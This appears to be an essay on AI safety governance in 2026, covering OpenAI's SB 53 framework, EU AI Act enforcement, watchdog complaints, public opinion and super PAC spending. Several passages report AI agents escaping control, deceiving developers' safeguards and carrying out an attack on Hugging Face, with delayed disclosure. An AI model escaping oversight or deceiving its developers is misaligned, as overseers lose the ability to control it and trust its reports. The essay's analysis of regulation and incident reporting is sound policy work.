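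Much of the rest of the document is not new. Its second and third risk tiers for biology closely match the High and Critical thresholds OpenAI already used. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it decides what level is acceptable. The section on manipulation describes the company's approach as "exploratory" and contains no tiers.

OpenAI also named the new document as its official framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. California can penalise a developer for not following its official framework, so a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce. The risk of penalties also gives developers a reason to put as little as possible in their official frameworks.

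Release practice shows less sign of change. Google published a thin model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro after SB 53 took effect, and a far longer report on Gemini 4 Argon after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Enforcement may have encouraged the longer report, but Argon was also a more dangerous model. OpenAI cited an attack by its agents and its own risk thresholds as the reasons for its pauses that summer.

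Signing the European Code does not separate careful developers from careless ones. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, Mistral got an F for safety frameworks although it had signed the whole Code, and xAI failed overall although it had signed the safety chapter. Meta, which had signed nothing, was the only company whose grade rose. This comparison is weak because the EU AI Act and SB 53 bind Meta too. The Code also lets a company give its framework to the AI Office without publishing all of it, so Mistral may have complied in private.

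Incident reports should be the best evidence, but California keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. The public evidence is discouraging. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, nine months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI voluntarily published a new policy of disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain".

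SB 53 requires a report to the state, so OpenAI's late disclosure to the public does not prove that it broke the law. The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, deception by the model counts only when the deception undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges could fall outside that definition, even though a regulator would want such early warnings.

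### Has anyone broken the California law?

The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of this. The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, which OpenAI treated as High risk for cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards against the model deceiving or working against its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also act alone for long periods. Its tests suggested that this model could not.

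The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, according to Fortune (2026). That seems right, because a company that interprets its own rule after the rule becomes inconvenient will nearly always find that it complied. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

In September the group complained again, about GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, Capital's Romanian summary of Fortune's reporting, the group alleges that OpenAI published no risk tiers for these releases, although its new framework sorts risks into tiers from one to three. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law, that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and that the new framework explains how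 its practices meet legal requirements.

The charge is stronger for loss of control than for cyberattacks or manipulation. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, which clearly corresponds to tier three, and there were no tiers to publish for manipulation. The framework's promise to use tiers also applies only "where appropriate and practicable". But the framework does define three tiers for loss of control, a risk that the Preparedness Framework does not assess separately. Astra's users therefore did not learn its tier for the risk that worried people most that summer.

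No official finding on either complaint is known. After the first, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. When it later announced its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, it said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office). The first page of the state's complaint does not mention SB 53, but the alleged breaches of OpenAI's internal policies are close to what SB 53 forbids, and unfair competition law can cover business practices that violate another statute.

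Even a successful case under SB 53 might cost OpenAI little. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $50 million by waiting for proper tests, and skipping them carries a 30 per cent chance of a penalty. Fines for three violations in California could total at most $3 million, so the expected fine is at most $900,000. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, which is $600 million here, so the expected fine is up to $180 million. Only the European fine would make waiting cheaper, assuming the Commission imposed something near the maximum. Bad publicity and a court order could make waiting cheaper in California too.

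### What has Europe done with its powers?

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

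The duty to publish a summary had existed for a year and is among the easiest in the Act to meet, yet more than 30 companies in the second set had apparently ignored it while nobody could punish them. Some may have had an excuse, since companies have until 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. It would be useful to know how many published a summary after receiving the letter, because that would show fairly clearly what enforcement adds to a duty.

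On safety, the Commission has asked more questions but imposed no known penalty. In September a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These are good questions about conduct, and a company that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine.

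| | Duties to disclose | Duties about safety | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model documents, training summaries, serious incidents | Assess and reduce the gravest risks, and secure the model | Requests for information; no known fine or recall of a model |
| California SB 53 | Framework, reports on new models, critical incidents | Follow the company's own framework | No known penalty |
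| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Not yet in force |

The Commission could restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it, but its power over models still in testing is less certain. The Act's duties mainly apply to models that a company supplies in the EU, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that one of the two models behind the attack had not been released. The Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions it was concerned about or whether they were available in Europe.

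In November the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine models directly. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* also describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

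Europe's other digital laws suggest that the threat of a penalty might change what a company does. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of 890 million euros for breaking its rules on large online platforms, and in September the company changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. Anyone with a browser can check that change, but the Commission will need its own experts inside the company, or the model inside its own laboratory, to check whether a developer has secured its test environment.

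## How much do these norms depend on public support?

Elected politicians wrote the AI laws in California and Europe, and elected attorneys general have brought most of the lawsuits by states, so campaigners have good reason to seek public support. But a majority may agree with a norm without caring much about it, and people who care strongly may be unable to impose consequences on those who ignore them.

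Suppose 80 per cent of a district's 300,000 voters want the law to require safety tests for AI models. If one in a hundred supporters would change their vote over the issue, a representative who backs the requirement gains at most 2,400 votes. If one in ten of the 60,000 opponents would do the same, perhaps because they work in the industry, she loses up to 6,000. She may well side with the minority, and a poll that measured only agreement would not show why.

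### How strongly do people feel about AI?

Public support is broad. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. That question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, though few respondents would expect it to affect them. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October 2025 that 77 per cent of Californians in another poll wanted the government to make AI companies test their systems for safety and plan how to reduce harm.

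A year later AI had become a voting issue, but mainly because of data centres, the buildings where developers train and run their models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls found data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, though not the most crucial issue. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it. Neither result shows how many voters would put the testing of new models ahead of prices or wages.

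Polls about data centres also vary with the place and the question. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites an August survey by the news site Heatmap in which 75 per cent of the public opposed data centres in their communities. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an October poll by Ohio Northern University in which 55 per cent of Ohio adults were opposed. It also cites a Pew survey in which six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre nearby, which is a milder answer than opposing one.

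### What have opponents of data centres won?

Residents have fought proposed data centres by lobbying the councils whose approval the projects need and, in some places, by forcing a vote. By one estimate, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These totals mix postponed projects with cancelled ones, and companies don't build everything they plan, so the amount of construction actually lost was probably smaller.

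On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of those who voted on the measures rejected development, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of them. It also repeats a campaign group's claim that the industry and its allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, the spending achieved very little. But opposition in these places was already strong enough to get a measure on the ballot, so the 77 per cent is a poor guide to opinion across the whole country.

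The limits are also narrower than some headlines suggested. The New Republic's headline says that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but its article counts outright bans in at least six localities, and the vote on North Dakota's only measure favoured the industry. National Law Review, which advises developers, explains that many measures apply only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, and that some last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Existing data centres may become more valuable, since new ones will be harder to build. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

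Microsoft responded in January 2026 by promising to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, and to replenish more water than it used. Anthropic made a similar promise about electricity bills a month later. Outsiders will find these promises hard to check, because a utility's contract with a large customer is often confidential and because whether a data centre has raised a household's bill depends on how regulators divide the cost of new power lines. It is unclear how far either company has kept its promises.

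Some responses did not include a promise. Marketing Brew's *Amid growing AI distrust, humanity takes a front seat in advertising* describes adverts that Meta and Anthropic ran last summer to reassure the public. The narrator of Meta's advert said the company was "doubling down" on people.

Local opposition has clearly changed where and when companies can build data centres, but it has done much less for the norms about testing and release. A town's 25-megawatt cap on a site doesn't require anyone to test a model, and the developer can try to build in another county. If enough towns set such caps, computing power would become scarcer and training might slow down, but developers would lose the same amount however careful they were.

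### Why do protests about extinction stay small?

About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, held in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead.

One explanation comes from a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction only 14. Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the index probably compares the harms with each other, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

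The trial is decent evidence that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign in Britain. It is weaker evidence about small campaigns, because a group like PauseAI depends on a few strongly persuaded people, and the argument can produce these whatever its average effect. ControlAI, another small group, used the same argument to win public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

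The Pennsylvania comparison is also unfair to the marchers. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and local officials could refuse the project. Nobody in London could stop AI development worldwide, so the marchers' demand was harder to meet as well as less popular.

Some safety groups have already changed what they talk about in public. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, launched an $8 million US advertising campaign. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes one advert about children growing up with machines for friends and another about the hands that built America. The campaign's supporters include Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer.

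Talking about catastrophe doesn't seem to make people care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems. This counts against the complaint that warnings of extinction distract the public, though they may still distract lawmakers and journalists, who have limited time.

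The largest attempt to popularise a slowdown so far is Team Human, which began on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Online creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers asked their audiences to sign a statement that AI is "moving faster than our ability to control it" and that countries should agree to slow it down. That total reflects the campaign's audience rather than its support, because many people subscribe to several of these creators and most subscribers will not sign.

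Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks signatories for a postcode, which lets the campaign pass each signature to the right representative. This is sensible because a legislator has more reason to care about 500 names from her district than about a million from elsewhere. The campaign could not have prompted Amodei's call to slow the pace, which he published three weeks earlier.

### What did the industry's money buy?

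Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Much of the funding for both networks came from the technology industry.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light set of federal rules, overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
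| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's report soon after the election. They make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reviewed the election filings a few days before the vote and found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He also reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

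Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and his defeat in June was Leading the Future's best-known success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry's money may therefore have helped remove an opponent without producing an ally. The spending may still have frightened other legislators, but we can't tell from the result of one race.

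The victory also had drawbacks. Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million, but he dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected strongly. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

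In the general election, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

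*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes strong national headwinds against Republicans, so some of these Democrats would probably have won without mentioning AI. According to Stan, most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including those the pro-safety side supported. Still, politicians act on what they believe won an election. If they think closeness to AI companies loses votes, fewer of them will be willing to defend light rules.

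UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that wants more regulation, plans to oppose industry-backed candidates.

### Pressure on critics and on the states

Companies can also make it harder to criticise them. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the small non-profit that worked on California's SB 53. An NBC News investigation, cited by Transformer, found that OpenAI had sent sweeping demands to more of its critics than people had realised, including the 76-year-old San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI was looking for links to Elon Musk and did not find them.

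OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas to find out who funded its critics. That reason made more sense for Encode, which had filed a brief on Musk's side, than for a charity decades older than OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas, while Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called them "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics". They didn't deter Public Citizen, which joined the lawsuit against five developers in November 2026, but it is a large organisation with its own lawyers. If smaller groups decided to stay quiet, there would be no record of it.

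The federal government has pressured states not to regulate AI. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order with much the same purpose. It directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some funds from states that kept them. A president can't repeal a state's law, so Birhane and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they describe it as banning state AI regulation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

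The administration has since accepted some checks on developers, as long as they are voluntary. Besides the White House Accord, it agreed with the companies in August 2026 on a framework for federal review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish the rules. Without access to them, voters and campaigners cannot hold a company to what it promised.

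### Should safety advocates keep their allies?

People who worry about catastrophic risks have had to decide whether to campaign alongside parents, unions and opponents of data centres. In October 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht argued that they should instead make a deal with the industry, in which Congress would regulate frontier AI and in return override state AI laws much more widely. Leicht expected child safety and jobs to crowd out frontier safety as the public paid more attention to AI, and the new super PACs to weaken the safety advocates' position further. On that view, the advocates should bargain before they lose their influence.

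Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, called this a terrible idea. He thought the threat from the super PACs was exaggerated. He also thought the deal couldn't pass, because Democrats would demand exceptions to the override and each exception would lose Republican votes. Advocates who abandoned their partners, he argued, would struggle to find new ones for the next dispute. He suggested a smaller trade, in which Congress would require transparency and perhaps testing from frontier developers and would override state laws only on those subjects.

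A year of events has supported Hashim's case more than Leicht's. Leading the Future did not come to dominate Congress, and voters became more hostile to the industry. But Leicht was right that other subjects would get most of the attention, since November's ballot measures were about power, water and land. The two predictions are compatible because safety advocates may be in a stronger political position than Leicht feared while having less say in what the public demands.

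Many advocacy groups have chosen to build a broad coalition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute helped to found, has more than 50 member organisations. Groups this different can agree that humans should stay in charge, but they will find it harder to agree on details such as whether an evaluator needs four or eight weeks with a model. A company could also satisfy many of them with better rules for teenagers and cheaper electricity.

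The coalition does bring frontier safety to the attention of people who would otherwise ignore it. States suing OpenAI sought limits on self-improving models. Few voters had demanded those limits, but the states combined them with a complaint about teenagers that both political parties supported.

### Can a small group do without the public?

Some of the clearest changes in developers' plans owed little to mass opinion. The coalition that fought OpenAI's restructuring needed two attorneys general to listen, and probably few voters were following the argument about profit caps. Google's engineers could threaten to leave in 2018 because other companies wanted to hire them. OpenAI's former employees got their exit agreements changed with the help of one journalist.

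The two attorneys general were elected, so they did depend on voters, but only in the weaker sense that they needed the public not to object. Hardly anyone was going to vote against an official for making a rich company honour its charitable purpose. The governments that admitted eastern Europe to the European Union were in a similar position. An official can act on a norm without active public support as long as nobody has organised opposition to her. Leading the Future tried to create such opposition by making an example of Bores.

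Staff depend on public support even less, but they can lose their advantage when a more powerful customer opposes them, as happened with Google employees' second letter about military work. Public anger might have helped them, as it helped change the wording of OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

Broad agreement in polls has little effect unless somebody can use it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 policy questions in the best-known study of whether American policy follows public opinion, and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect. Other scholars have objected that average and wealthy citizens usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose preferences influenced policy. Even so, the Gallup majority for safety rules has existed since at least 2025, and Congress has still not passed a law requiring developers to test their models.

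A slowdown that binds every American developer would need a federal law. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He had an interest in making it sound difficult, but he is right under the Senate's usual rules. If the president vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers. Although a few researchers can persuade one attorney general to hold up a deal, they would need many voters who care about the result to get 67 senators to override a veto.
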